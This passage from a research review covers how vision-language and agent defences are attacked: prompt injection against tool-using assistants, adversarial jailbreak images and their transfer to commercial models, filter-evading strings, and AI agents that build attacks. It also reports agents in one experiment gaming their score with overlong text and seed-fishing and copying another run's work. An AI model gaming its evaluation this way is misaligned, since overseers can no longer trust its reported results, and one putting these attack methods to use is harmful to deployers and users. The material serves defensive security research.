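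Researchers still use interchangeable encoders. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) fine-tunes CLIP once to resist adversarial images, then swaps it into LLaVA. Its stated reason is that separate training for every task would require too many resources.

A developer can't tell from ordinary test scores which model is more robust. In *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025) attacked LLaVA and Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision, neither of which had a special defence. Llama was less accurate on clean images but lost less accuracy under attack.

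### A guarantee from random noise

A better attack could lower any of the robust scores above. Certified robustness instead relies on a proof that no perturbation up to a certain size can change the answer. The method that works on the largest networks is randomised smoothing. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the standard guarantee for it.

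The defender makes many copies of a picture, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. Suppose the classifier gives that answer with probability *p*, which must be above one half. The majority answer then stays the same for every change to the picture whose size is less than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

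Size here means Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values, which are scaled from 0 to 1. Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the point with a fraction *p* of the area under the standard normal curve to its left. With σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(*p*) is about 1.28, so *R* is about 0.64.

The proof works because changing the picture by δ merely shifts the cloud of noisy copies, and a small shift leaves most of the old cloud and the new one overlapping. Cohen and colleagues showed that, in the worst case, the share of copies that still get the original answer is

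$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

In the example, the majority class keeps at least 75 per cent of the votes after a shift of 0.3. At a shift of 0.64, its guaranteed share falls to 50 per cent, so its majority is no longer certain. The proof holds regardless of how the classifier works or how the attacker searches, so obfuscated gradients can't inflate the result.

In practice the defender has to estimate *p*. Cohen and colleagues did this with 100,000 noisy copies of each picture and accepted a 0.1 per cent chance of a false certificate. One of their classifiers labelled 67 per cent of ImageNet photographs correctly, and 49 per cent both correctly and with a certified radius of at least 0.5. Their best classifier for a radius of 3.0 labelled 44 per cent correctly, and 12 per cent both correctly and with a certified radius of at least 3.0.

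### What the certificate leaves out

A radius of 0.64 is tiny for a whole picture. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, give a rule for converting certificates from one measure of distance to another. For a colour picture 224 pixels wide and high, the radius is divided by the square root of 150,528, or about 388, so the certificate covers a change of about 0.4/255 to every pixel value. A perturbation that changes every pixel value by 16/255, the smallest jailbreak budget in Qi and colleagues' tests, has a Euclidean size of about 24, or 38 times the certified radius.

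Visible patches also fall outside the radius. A patch that covers 2 per cent of such a picture and changes each value there by half the available range has a size of about 27. Adding written instructions to a picture or rotating it can also exceed the radius while leaving the picture legible to a person.

A certificate also doesn't show that the answer is right. If an attacker altered the picture before it arrived, the guarantee applies to the altered picture, and the defender may certify the attacker's answer. Cullen and colleagues give the example of a classifier that always gives the same label, which is certified on every input but useless. They worry that the word "guarantee" will persuade companies to neglect other protection, and call the result "security theater".

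Computing time was also a serious obstacle. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet picture on a 2018 graphics card. Text output was another problem, because two noisy copies of an image rarely produce the same sentence. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) made progress on both. In its method, a second language model sorts the answers, either into harmful and harmless or into groups with the same meaning, and the votes are counted by group. With LLaVA 1.6 and σ = 0.5, 100 noisy copies took 2.8 seconds on four data-centre processors and gave about half the radius that 10,000 copies gave.

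Seferis and colleagues tested this on harmful requests from Qi and colleagues. Their certificates are far too small to support their description of the method as provably defending against such attacks. With σ = 0.5 and 10,000 copies, the radius can't exceed about 1.6 even if every copy gets the same verdict, while the jailbreak images can lie at a distance of 24 or more. For one request the method gave no certificate, because the model mostly complied.

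The sorting model adds another weakness. Seferis and colleagues prove that the certificate remains valid if the sorter errs less than half the time, but they assume that it errs equally often on harmful and harmless answers. Suppose it labels 40 per cent of harmful answers harmless and never labels a harmless answer harmful. If it judges 90 per cent of answers harmless, the true share is only 83 per cent, and the correct radius is 0.48 instead of 0.64. The guarantee also covers only the majority verdict, so a system that certifies "harmless" at *p* = 0.9 and then shows the user a single noisy answer could still produce a harmful one about one time in ten.

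### Whether only certified defences deserve trust

*Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) gives fuller support to the forum commenter's demand that every new defence come with a proof. The paper presents certificates as a way to end the cycle of defences and attacks, and resistance to small perturbations as a minimum requirement for safety-critical uses. Many tested defences later failed, so the demand is reasonable wherever a useful certificate is available.

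It would exclude too much as a rule for multimodal models. It would reject adversarial training, whose best-known version has withstood years of attack but has no proof of robustness. It would also reject AdvXLCLIP-L, which still answers a quarter of questions correctly under perturbations too large for any practical certificate to cover. And it could favour a smoothed model guaranteed only against changes of less than 1/255, even if its users are worried about attacks many times larger.

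A certificate proves a minimum level of robustness, while the strongest attack anyone has tried gives a maximum. For changes of 8/255 or more, the proven minimum for a multimodal model is currently close to zero, so developers have to rely on attacks as evidence. The drop in FARE's caption score from 39.0 to 13.0 is a good reason to check who ran those attacks and how much effort they put in.

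## The 2025 test of twelve language-model defences

In October 2025, fourteen researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, ETH Zürich and several smaller organisations bypassed all twelve of the published language-model defences they tested. Most of the designers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports success rates above 90 per cent against most of the defences. Carlini had helped break image defences in 2018 and 2020, and Tramèr, another main contributor, had led the 2020 study.

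The twelve defences deal with hostile text, not images. But several protect the kind of assistant that Bailey and colleagues had in mind in 2023, one that reads material from strangers and can act on it.

### What the defences do

Three of the defences change only the prompt. Spotlighting puts special markers around trusted text and tells the model to attend to it. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after any outside material. RPO adds a passage optimised to discourage harmful answers. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign retrain the model on examples of attacks. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are separate classifiers that screen text for attacks.

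Data Sentinel and MELON both depend on a secret. Data Sentinel prompts a model to repeat a hidden key while ignoring the incoming text, and flags the text as hostile if the model fails to repeat the key. MELON runs an assistant twice, the second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the assistant tries to use the same tools both times, the instruction to use them probably came from the outside material.

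Nasr and colleagues tested most of the prompt-injection defences on AgentDojo, a simulated workplace in which an assistant with tools such as chat and a calendar comes across planted instructions. The reported attack success rate against MetaSecAlign there was 2 per cent, but a purpose-built search raised it to 96 per cent. Against MELON, on the open model Llama 3.3, the search succeeded 76 per cent of the time without information about the defence and 95 per cent of the time when the attacker knew how MELON worked.

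### Four ways to search

In every attack, the attacker repeatedly proposes texts, scores how well each one works and uses the best to propose more. Gradient methods use the model's weights to estimate which changes would help, then look for real words close to the result. Nasr and colleagues consider these methods unreliable on text and used one only against RPO, where it succeeded 96 per cent of the time.

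In the reinforcement-learning attack, a second language model writes the hostile text, using the methods section of the paper describing the defence. It receives the defended system's response and a score, and tries again for up to five rounds. Training then adjusts its weights towards whatever scored well. The evolutionary search keeps a pool of candidate texts and doesn't train any model. One language model rewrites the promising candidates and another grades the results from 1 to 10, with a limit of 800 queries.

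The fourth method was a public contest with over 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Participants typed their attempts into a web page and watched the assistant respond. They didn't know whether a defence was running.

### What a fixed test misses

The table compares the evolutionary search with a fixed attack template from AgentDojo. The second column shows the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed with each defence in place.

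| Defence | Ordinary tasks, Gemini | Fixed attack, Gemini | Search, Gemini | Fixed attack, GPT-5 Mini | Search, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
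| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, so a designer who used it to test any of these defences on that model would have measured perfect security.

The results for GPT-5 Mini are less one-sided than the paper's headline finding. Nasr and colleagues write that the prompting defences add no robustness, yet the attack success rate on this model was 75 per cent without Spotlighting and 47 per cent with it. The difference may be due to chance, since they ran the search once per scenario and report that its results vary a lot between runs. They believe a bigger search budget would break GPT-5 Mini too, which is plausible but untested. PIGuard did best on Gemini, but using it meant losing nearly half of the ordinary work.

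The test didn't cover designs in which the assistant fixes its plan before reading any outside material, so that outside text can't change the plan. Nasr and colleagues left these out because their attack would be certain to fail in most of the scenarios they had selected. They note that this approach suits only some tasks and makes the assistant less useful. Several of them had helped create one such design, CaMeL.

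### People against programs

The contest and the evolutionary search both covered 29 scenarios. At least one participant succeeded in each, while the search succeeded in 69 per cent. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is uneven, because it sets one run of the search against as many as several hundred people. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75 per cent, and the other two did worse than the search.

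The share of submissions that succeeded would not be a fairer measure, because it depends on who took part and how often they tried. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 28.8 per cent of submissions succeeded without a defence and 43.7 per cent succeeded with Spotlighting, but this difference does not show that Spotlighting helps attackers.

Still, nobody would expect such a contest to be close with images, because people can't find an adversarial perturbation by hand and projected gradient descent finds one in minutes. No program is as dependable for attacking text, so a defence may pass every automated test its designers can run and still fail against a person who thinks of a good attack.

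### Whether standards had fallen

Much of the experience with images carries over to language models. Nasr and colleagues needed only existing kinds of attack, adapted to each defence. Retraining a model on a fixed set of attacks failed as a defence, as it had with images.

Text answers are harder to score than a classifier's labels, however, which are either right or wrong. Another model usually has to judge whether an answer is harmful, and an attacker can fool that model. In the StruQ test, the attacking model learned to raise its score by repeating a phrase many times, which exploited language models' tendency to echo. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked all successful attacks by hand.

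*The Attacker Moves Second* argues that the evaluation of language-model defences had become "strictly worse" than the evaluation of image defences a decade earlier. Many designers were testing against old lists of jailbreaks, and others ran a standard optimisation attack without adapting it to their defence. Taken literally, the claim is hard to reconcile with Tramèr and colleagues' estimate that almost no image defences faced adaptive attacks in 2017. Nearly all did in 2020, and standards had clearly fallen since then. The comparison with the earlier period is fairer if it is about the strength of the attacks, because an off-the-shelf image attack was at least good at finding adversarial images.

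Neglect can't be the whole explanation. David Wagner, one of the three researchers behind the 2018 break, co-authored both StruQ and MetaSecAlign. Chuan Guo, whose image filters were defeated in that break, also co-authored MetaSecAlign. Both knew from experience what an adaptive attack can do, but they had no standard attack for text as strong as the one for images.

None of the defences' designers outside the team appears to have published a reply. Two members of the team were in effect testing their own work, because Chawin Sitawarin had co-designed StruQ and Sander Schulhoff had written the description of prompt sandwiching that the paper cites.

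### AI agents that write attacks

If good adaptive attacks depend on scarce experts, an AI agent that could do their work would change who can test or break a defence. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how close agents were to doing so. They searched more than 600,000 papers for image defences with public code and got 51 implementations running. They added 24 tidier versions from a self-study course. An agent received a defence's code and 1,000 pictures, and had to return altered pictures within a fixed perturbation budget. It succeeded if the defence's accuracy fell below half its ordinary level.

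General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences. A purpose-built agent worked in stages. Using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model for real research code, it got 31 of the 51 defences running in the required form, obtained a gradient for 22, made a one-step attack work on 13 and broke 11. Obfuscated gradients were a common obstacle. In one case the agent replaced a filter's missing gradient with the sum of the picture's pixel values, which gives an attack no useful direction. Carlini and colleagues published the agents' logs online as *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*.

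That was in March 2025. By the conference version in July, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) had tested a newer model, Claude Opus 4, which broke 30 per cent of the real defences by itself. All the agents together broke 37 per cent of the real defences and 87 per cent of the course versions. Even a perfect attacker might not reach 100 per cent. A network that kept 47 per cent accuracy under attack, as the one by Mądry and colleagues did in 2018, would count as broken only if its ordinary accuracy were above 94 per cent.

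More recent agents have improved on the attacks themselves. For *Claudini* (2026), researchers gave agents a library of 33 published attacks on text, the results of each, and a script that scored new attacks under a fixed computing budget. In each run, the agents wrote, tested and revised search algorithms about a hundred times. They developed their best algorithms by forcing small, unrelated models to produce random strings. Those algorithms made MetaSecAlign output an attacker's chosen word in all 50 test cases, while the best human-designed attack, even after automatic tuning, succeeded in 82 per cent.

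This is an easier goal than getting an assistant to misuse its tools, so the 100 per cent figure is not directly comparable with the 96 per cent from the evolutionary search. The result still weakens the view that gradients are of little use on text, since much of the earlier trouble seems to have come from poor tuning. The agents mostly recombined old ideas. Kimi K2.6, an open model, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, so a company could not prevent this kind of work by restricting access to its own models.

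### What withholding code still buys

A researcher who describes an attack but keeps the code private is relying on the attack being hard to rebuild. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had AI agents rebuild 30 published text jailbreaks, which took an average of 28 minutes each. For eight of them, the agents had only the paper to work from. On average, the 30 rebuilt attacks succeeded about as often as the originals, though individual success rates typically differed by 6 percentage points in either direction.

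For five attacks with public code, Fang and colleagues also ran the process with the code hidden. Access to the code raised the average success rate from 66.5 to 86.3 per cent. The gain was only about 5 points for two simple attacks, but nearly 49 for the most elaborate. They had picked some of the five because the rebuilt versions had outperformed the originals by the most, so the average gain of about 20 points may overstate the usual benefit. Withholding code therefore still hinders an attacker, mainly when the attack has many parts that the paper doesn't fully specify.

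The *Claudini* experiments suggest that releasing attack code also helps automated attackers, which can build on it. When the Opus agent started with one older attack instead of the whole library, its best result had about 18 times as much remaining error, even though it could search the internet. But withholding one more program would do little to hinder an attacker who already has 33, and no single researcher can withdraw the collection.

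None of this directly measures attacks that use adversarial images. Fang and colleagues covered only text attacks that don't need the model's weights, and say that image attacks would require further development. For an undefended open model, the standard method is public and well documented, so keeping an implementation private probably adds very little protection. It adds more when the attack targets an unusual defence, because the 2025 agents often failed to get a defence's code running in the required form, or to find a usable gradient once they had. Even when Carlini and colleagues gave their agents the published paper that had broken a defence, the success rate didn't improve significantly. Those models are now old, so that result may no longer hold.

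Nasr and colleagues accept that others could misuse their automated attack, but argue that withholding it would be more dangerous because companies would keep deploying defences that only appear to work. The argument is stronger now that agents can rebuild so much from a description. But it concerns testing tools and has little bearing on finished attacks that work against systems already in use.

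### The cost of testing before publication

In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody could automate adaptive testing. AI agents can now make at least a first attempt cheaply. In the March 2025 version of *AutoAdvExBench*, model fees were $0.51 to $3.74 per defence. *Claudini* needed more computation, up to 10^18 operations for each attack on the 70-billion-parameter MetaSecAlign, which takes one data-centre processor roughly an hour. *Claudini* proposes that any defence claimed to be robust should at least survive such agents.

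The proposal is sensible as long as the test is treated only as a minimum. An agent's failure to break a defence is weak evidence that the defence is secure, since the 2025 agents failed against most of the real code they were given. Nasr and colleagues also warn designers against making resistance to automated attacks their goal, since a defence built to stop one program may do nothing against another.

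Agents need supervision as well. In one *Claudini* run, the agent ran out of real improvements and began making the attack text longer than allowed and trying random seeds until one scored well. These changes lowered the reported error but didn't help on new cases. Another agent found a rival's work on the same machine and started copying it, and the researchers had to stop and rewind the run.

A test that takes little effort is most useful if it also helps the designer decide what to repair. In *Agent Hacks Agents*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) had AI researchers attack coding assistants and record why each attack worked, under what condition, and what evidence would disprove the explanation. On new cases, attacks based on these explanations succeeded 47.0 per cent of the time, compared with 32.8 per cent for the best competing method. Repairing the recorded conditions cut attack success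 on one benchmark by 41 percentage points. A designer would still have to let the attackers study the repairs and start again before calling the repaired assistants robust.

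## Whether images built on open models fool closed ones

An attacker who wants to fool a closed model usually has to build the image using an open model and rely on it working on the closed one too. How often this succeeds determines whether publishing an attack on an open model mainly endangers people who use that model or also exposes closed products.

### Transfer among three open models

In 2023, Qi and colleagues built jailbreak images on each of three open models and tested them on the other two. They used the same provocative text openings as in their purification test, and counted an output as toxic if the detector found at least one of six kinds of toxicity in it.

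| Image built on | MiniGPT-4 | InstructBLIP | LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 34.8% | 34.2% | 9.2% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 67.2% | 57.5% | 17.9% |
| InstructBLIP | 52.4% | 61.3% | 20.6% |
| LLaVA | 44.8% | 46.5% | 52.3% |

Every image made every model's output more toxic. Transfer was strongest between MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP, which share the language model Vicuna. Images built on the other models roughly doubled the share of LLaVA's outputs that were toxic, a far smaller increase than LLaVA's own image caused.

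The test favors the attacker because Qi and colleagues tried images made at each of their four budget settings and reported whichever transferred best for each pair of models. It also required only that the models continue a provocative text in a toxic way, so the table doesn't show that an image made on another model would get LLaVA to answer a request it normally refuses.

### A search across forty models

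Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2025) tested that directly and on a much larger scale in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*. Luke Bailey, who had led the work on image hijacks, was a co-author. The researchers used more than 40 open models, including 18 they had built themselves. Most belonged to a family that combines various encoders and language models, so the researchers could vary one component at a time. They optimised each image to make a model give useful answers to harmful requests, and Claude 3 Opus scored how harmful and useful the answers were.

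They first attacked 30 models one at a time. Each image jailbroke the model it was built on within about 500 steps, but none transferred to another model, even when the two shared an encoder or a language model.

They then built single images against eight models at once, using three different groups of eight. Each image jailbroke all eight models in its group and none outside it. Attacking eight models took about as many steps as attacking one. Images that jailbreak a given model must therefore be plentiful, and the search could find one that worked on all eight models but not on others.

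Images transferred partially, and only between nearly identical models. Four models started with the same encoder, language model and projector, and differed only in how much extra data they were trained on. An image built on one of them raised the others' scores from about 15 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, compared with 87.5 per cent on the model it was built on. An image also worked on later versions of the same model, but less well the longer they had been trained. It failed completely on a model that started from the same parts but whose developers trained the projector alone before training it with the language model.

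Schaeffer and colleagues did get images to transfer when they used many near-copies of the target as surrogates. An attacker would rarely have near-copies of a secret model, but might well have one if the target were an open model that a company had lightly retrained for its own product.

Schaeffer and colleagues mostly failed to find transferable jailbreaks despite serious efforts, but they don't claim that such jailbreaks are impossible. One explanation they suggest is that an image gives the optimiser so many pixel values to adjust, about 150,000, that it can exploit peculiarities of one model that no other model shares.

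### Attacks on commercial models

*Multi-Faceted Attack* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, November 2025) reports success on 58.5 per cent of harmful requests across 17 models and on 52.8 per cent across the nine commercial ones, though the listed results for those nine average 52.2. The attack has three parts: a text that presents the harmful request as part of a harmless-looking task, a string of characters that misleads the filters screening requests and answers, and an adversarial image that imitates a written instruction to misbehave.

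They built one image on the encoder and projector of LLaVA-1.6 with a budget of 128/255, and another on InternVL with 64/255. These budgets are large, since 128/255 lets every pixel value change by half its range. They tried both images on commercial models and reported the better result. They used 40 requests from Qi and colleagues, and five people voted on whether each answer fulfilled the request.

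For comparison, Yang and colleagues also tested two other attacks. One was GPTFuzzer, which uses only text. The other was the strongest image released by Qi and colleagues, who had built it on MiniGPT-4 with no limit on how much the pixels could change. The table covers the seven commercial models tested against all three attacks.

| Commercial model | Released 2023 image | Text only (GPTFuzzer) | Combined attack |
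|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7.5% | 0% | 42.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 7.5% | 0% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.0% | 0% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 25.0% | 77.5% | 62.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.0% | 30.0% | 37.5% |
| Grok 2 Vision | 22.5% | 97.5% | 90.0% |
| SOLAR-Mini | 17.5% | 62.5% | 45.0% |

The first column is the most direct evidence on whether a published image endangers closed products. The 2023 image worked on these models for between two and ten of the 40 requests. There is no figure for the same models without an attack, so they may have answered some of these requests anyway.

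Text alone beat the combined attack on three of the seven models but failed completely on the three OpenAI models, which Yang and colleagues attribute to OpenAI's content filters. The combined attack did get through on those models, but that may be due to the string designed to mislead filters rather than the image.

Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, tried to solve the problem of too many degrees of freedom. Their method, UltraBreak, favours smooth patterns that still work when the picture is moved, turned or resized, and it rewards answers for having the right meaning rather than one exact wording. The attack has no perturbation budget and produces a visibly strange picture with letter-like shapes, which may transfer because most multimodal models learn to read text.

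The surrogate was Qwen2-VL, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Another language model judged whether each answer fulfilled the request. Five other open models fulfilled an average of 40.6 per cent of 315 held-out requests from the SafeBench collection without an attack, and 71.1 per cent with one. On AdvBench, whose requests the models nearly always refused without an attack, the average rose from 6.0 to 52.2 per cent.

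The effect was smaller on commercial models. Success rose from 26 to 39 per cent on GPT-4.1 nano, from 28 to 42 per cent on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and from 6 to 16 per cent on Claude 3 Haiku. Cui and colleagues had left out the most harmful requests and, judging by the percentages, only about 50 remained. Any one of these increases could be due to chance, although success rose on all three models.

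The same study tested two rivals to UltraBreak. An older method that optimises an image and a text together succeeded 97.8 per cent of the time on its surrogate but only 20.0 per cent on the other open models, about half the rate they showed with no attack. Schaeffer and colleagues had described this failure to transfer. FigStep, which writes the harmful request legibly into a picture, averaged 66.5 per cent without any optimisation, though it needs a new picture for each request.

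### How much of the success comes from the image

Both teams also tested parts of their attacks separately on open models. The averages below exclude the surrogates, since success on a surrogate doesn't show transfer. For this test, Yang and colleagues built the image on MiniGPT-4's encoder.

| Test | Plain request | Attack text only | Image only | Full attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, five models | 14.5% | 61.5% | 53.5% | 67.5% |
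| Cui and colleagues, SafeBench, four models | 40.9% | 40.8% | – | 71.8% |
| Cui and colleagues, AdvBench, four models | 6.3% | 25.5% | – | 57.6% |

In the test by Yang and colleagues, the image alone was often effective, but the text alone was slightly more so, and adding the image and the filter string to the text raised the success rate by only 6 percentage points. On one model, Qwen-VL-Chat, combining the parts made the attack less effective. The image alone succeeded 67.5 per cent of the time and the text alone 65 per cent, but the full attack succeeded 35 per cent of the time.

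UltraBreak depends more on its image, which added 31 percentage points to the text-only result on SafeBench and 32 on AdvBench. But part of the gain may come from attaching any strange picture. Cui and colleagues describe an image optimised without UltraBreak's restrictions as failing to transfer, but it still raised the SafeBench average from 40.8 to 52.0 per cent. Most of that increase came from one model, GLM-4.1V, which answered 46 per cent of the plain requests, 8 per cent with the attack text added, and 48 per cent with both the text and the picture. Testing a picture of random noise would show how much of the gain required an optimised image.

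Neither breakdown covers commercial models. The 52.8 per cent success rate is therefore for the text and image combined, and it does not show how often the image alone would jailbreak a closed model.

### Why a false description transfers more easily

Suppose an attacker wants a model to describe a dog as a cat. The attacker can work on the image encoder φ alone, starting from the dog picture *xₛ* and looking for a slightly altered picture whose vectors match those of a cat picture *xₜ*:

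$$\min_{\|x-x_s\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \left\| \phi(x) - \phi(x_t) \right\|_2^2$$

If the match were perfect, φ(*x*) would equal φ(*xₜ*). Then for any projector *W*, language model *f* and question *q*,

$$f\big(W\phi(x),\, q\big) = f\big(W\phi(x_t),\, q\big)$$

Every model built on that encoder would answer as if it had received the cat picture, including models the attacker never tried. Real matches are only approximate, so transfer isn't guaranteed, but the attacker doesn't need to know anything about the projector or the language model.

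A jailbreak offers no such shortcut, because no ordinary photograph makes a well-trained model abandon its refusals. The attacker can't copy that photograph's vectors and usually searches for a picture that makes a harmful answer *y* likely:

$$\max_x\ \log p_f\big(y \mid W\phi(x),\, q\big)$$

The solution depends on *W* and *f* as well as φ. Another model with the same encoder produces the same vectors from the picture but then processes them differently. This would explain why a shared encoder didn't help Schaeffer and colleagues, and why a change in how developers trained the projector was enough to stop transfer. Schaeffer and colleagues also concluded that the connection between encoder and language model is critical.

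Yang and colleagues nevertheless attribute the transfer of their jailbreak image to shared encoders. They describe a "monoculture" in which a picture that fools one encoder often fools the rest. Some of their results fit this explanation. The image alone succeeded on 50 and 85 per cent of requests with two models that use CLIP encoders, but on 17.5 per cent with Llama 3.2, which has a customised encoder. Llama 3.2 answered 10 per cent of requests without an attack.

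The argument is weaker for commercial products, whose makers mostly keep their encoders secret. Yang and colleagues say that most of these products use encoders derived from CLIP or from the vision transformer, a design that cuts an image into patches. But two encoders that share this design can have entirely different weights.

Two papers from 2026 test attacks on the encoder's output when the attacker has the encoder the target model uses. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026) attacked four open models using 1,000 pairs of unrelated pictures and perturbation budgets from about 13/255 to 51/255. A language model compared the models' descriptions. The attacks made the description wrong in some way at least 93 per cent of the time, and made it match a particular other picture between 1.6 and 47 per cent of the time, depending on the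 model and budget.

The attack also took only about 100 seconds on one model, while an attack through the complete model had produced nothing after 20 minutes. According to Zini and colleagues, the 3-billion-parameter version of that model shares its encoder with a 72-billion-parameter version. An attacker could presumably prepare an image for the large version without running it, though Zini and colleagues leave transfer to future work.

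Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026), in *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, attacked Qwen3-VL at the point where picture information enters the language model. They counted an attack as a complete success only if the model named the new object, confirmed that it was present and denied that the original object was there. This happened for 38.2 per cent of 469 picture pairs with a perturbation budget of 4/255 and for 64.4 per cent at 8/255. They did not test whether the images fooled other models, but they note that attacks that need to transfer typically use budgets of 8/255 to 16/255. The larger budget therefore partly makes up for not knowing the target model.

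The boldest claim about closed models is about making them describe images falsely. Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar cite a 2025 paper by Li and colleagues whose title gives a success rate above 90 per cent against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. They caution that such tests usually measure how much of the attacker's content appears in the description without checking whether the original content has gone, so a model that mentions both the dog and the cat could count as fooled. Even so, the rate is far higher than any in the jailbreak tests on OpenAI's models.

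### Changing an answer and controlling it

An attacker who wants a model to follow an instruction must do more than make it misdescribe an image. In *VisInject*, Liu and Lao (2026) measured the difference by hiding each of seven phrases, such as an invitation to visit a website, in seven pictures with a perturbation budget of 16/255. They asked four small open models 15 harmless questions about every picture and compared the answers with those for the unaltered version.

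Of 6,615 pairs of answers, 66.4 per cent differed noticeably in wording. Only 50 answers, or 0.76 per cent, contained anything related to the hidden phrase, and two contained it word for word. BLIP-2 supplied a third of the pairs and never changed its answer. Among the other three models, nearly every answer changed, and about 1.1 per cent contained something related to the phrase.

Liu and Lao suggest that BLIP-2's resistance may come partly from a component that compresses each picture into 32 vectors. But Qi and colleagues easily jailbroke MiniGPT-4, which also has such a component, so designers can't count on such a component for protection.

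The four models had also served as surrogates, so this was not strictly a transfer test, but the hidden phrase reached them indirectly. Liu and Lao first optimised a picture on the models, then passed it through CLIP and a separate network that turned it into faint noise for an ordinary photograph. This sometimes preserved the general idea but not the exact words, as when "card number" became "account number". Bailey and colleagues had optimised the final image directly on their target model at the same budget, and the model produced their exact sentence 99 per cent of the time. The low rate in *VisInject* therefore reflects its indirect method, not a general limit on image attacks. An attacker without access to a closed model also has to use some indirect method.

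Both word-for-word successes involved a screenshot of computer code, which the model described as a web browser, adding the attacker's address. Liu and Lao conclude that hidden phrases are reproduced most reliably when the question prompts the model to copy out text and the phrase suits the picture. An assistant that reads screens for its user routinely meets those conditions. However, when they uploaded the screenshot to GPT-4o, the chatbot detected the distortion, read the code correctly and did not give the address. They tried this only once and did not keep the transcript.

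### Which closed models researchers have tested

The newest closed models in these jailbreak tests are GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and their smaller versions. None of the studies above attacked the leading closed models of late 2026. Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar used GPT-5.6 Sol, but only to judge another model's answers.

It is hard to predict how newer models would do. The combined attack by Yang and colleagues succeeded on 47.5 per cent of requests with GPT-4V, 42.5 per cent with GPT-4o and 20 per cent with GPT-4.1, which suggests that OpenAI's later models were harder to jailbreak. Cui and colleagues likewise found that attacks generally transferred less well to larger targets. But attacks transferred better from larger surrogates, and attackers can now download much better surrogates than the 7-billion-parameter model used for UltraBreak.

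## What researchers owe when they publish an attack on an open model

A jailbreak image often works only on the model used to make it, so publishing an attack on an open model mainly endangers people who use that model or a close copy. They are also the hardest to protect, because nobody can fix every copy.

### Why the usual procedure fits badly

Coordinated disclosure works best when a vendor can deliver a patch. The publisher of an open model can't install a new version for the companies and individuals who run their own copies, and usually doesn't know who they are. Some of these users have retrained the model for their own products and would have to repeat that work on the new version.

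The flaw itself may be impossible to patch. Lent, Galinkin and colleagues (2025), in *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild*, point out that a weakness may run throughout a model or require prohibitively expensive retraining, so the publisher can only advise users on managing it. Their example is LAION-5B, a public collection of pictures and captions in which researchers found child abuse material. Its makers took the collection offline, but this did not change the models that others had already trained on it. Each developer had to choose between retraining and accepting the risk.

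A model's publisher may also learn nothing new from a report about an adversarial image. When someone reports a software bug, the vendor learns which lines of code to change. But a report that projected gradient descent fools an undefended model describes a weakness that almost all such models share, and the publisher probably knew about it when it released the weights.

Even sending the reports can be impractical. Lent and colleagues observe that notifying people takes personal correspondence, but researchers in this field try to test as many models as they can. Schaeffer and colleagues attacked more than 40 models in their search for transferable jailbreaks.

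Notifying the deployers of an open model can still do some good. Lent and colleagues discuss a thought experiment in which a medical implant has a security flaw and its manufacturer has gone out of business. Telling the patients respects their right to decide about their own bodies, but it may only frighten them, since nobody can repair the device. Deployers have more choices and can usually filter the model's answers, stop it from sending emails without approval, or switch to another model.

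### The case for publishing

An attacker who wants an adversarial image for an open model already has nearly everything they need. The weights are public, the standard algorithm dates from 2017, and working programs have been online since 2023. AI agents can also rebuild many attacks from a written description. Withholding one more program would therefore mostly inconvenience people who obey the rules.

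Defenders need the attack code more than attackers do. Lent and colleagues argue that criminals will find time to rebuild a useful attack, while the people who defend systems are busy with alerts, incidents and maintenance. Deployers who have retrained an open model can't tell from a paper whether their copy is still vulnerable, but they could find out by running the code. People who design defences need it too, because many of them have tested against a weak attack and wrongly concluded that their defence was strong.

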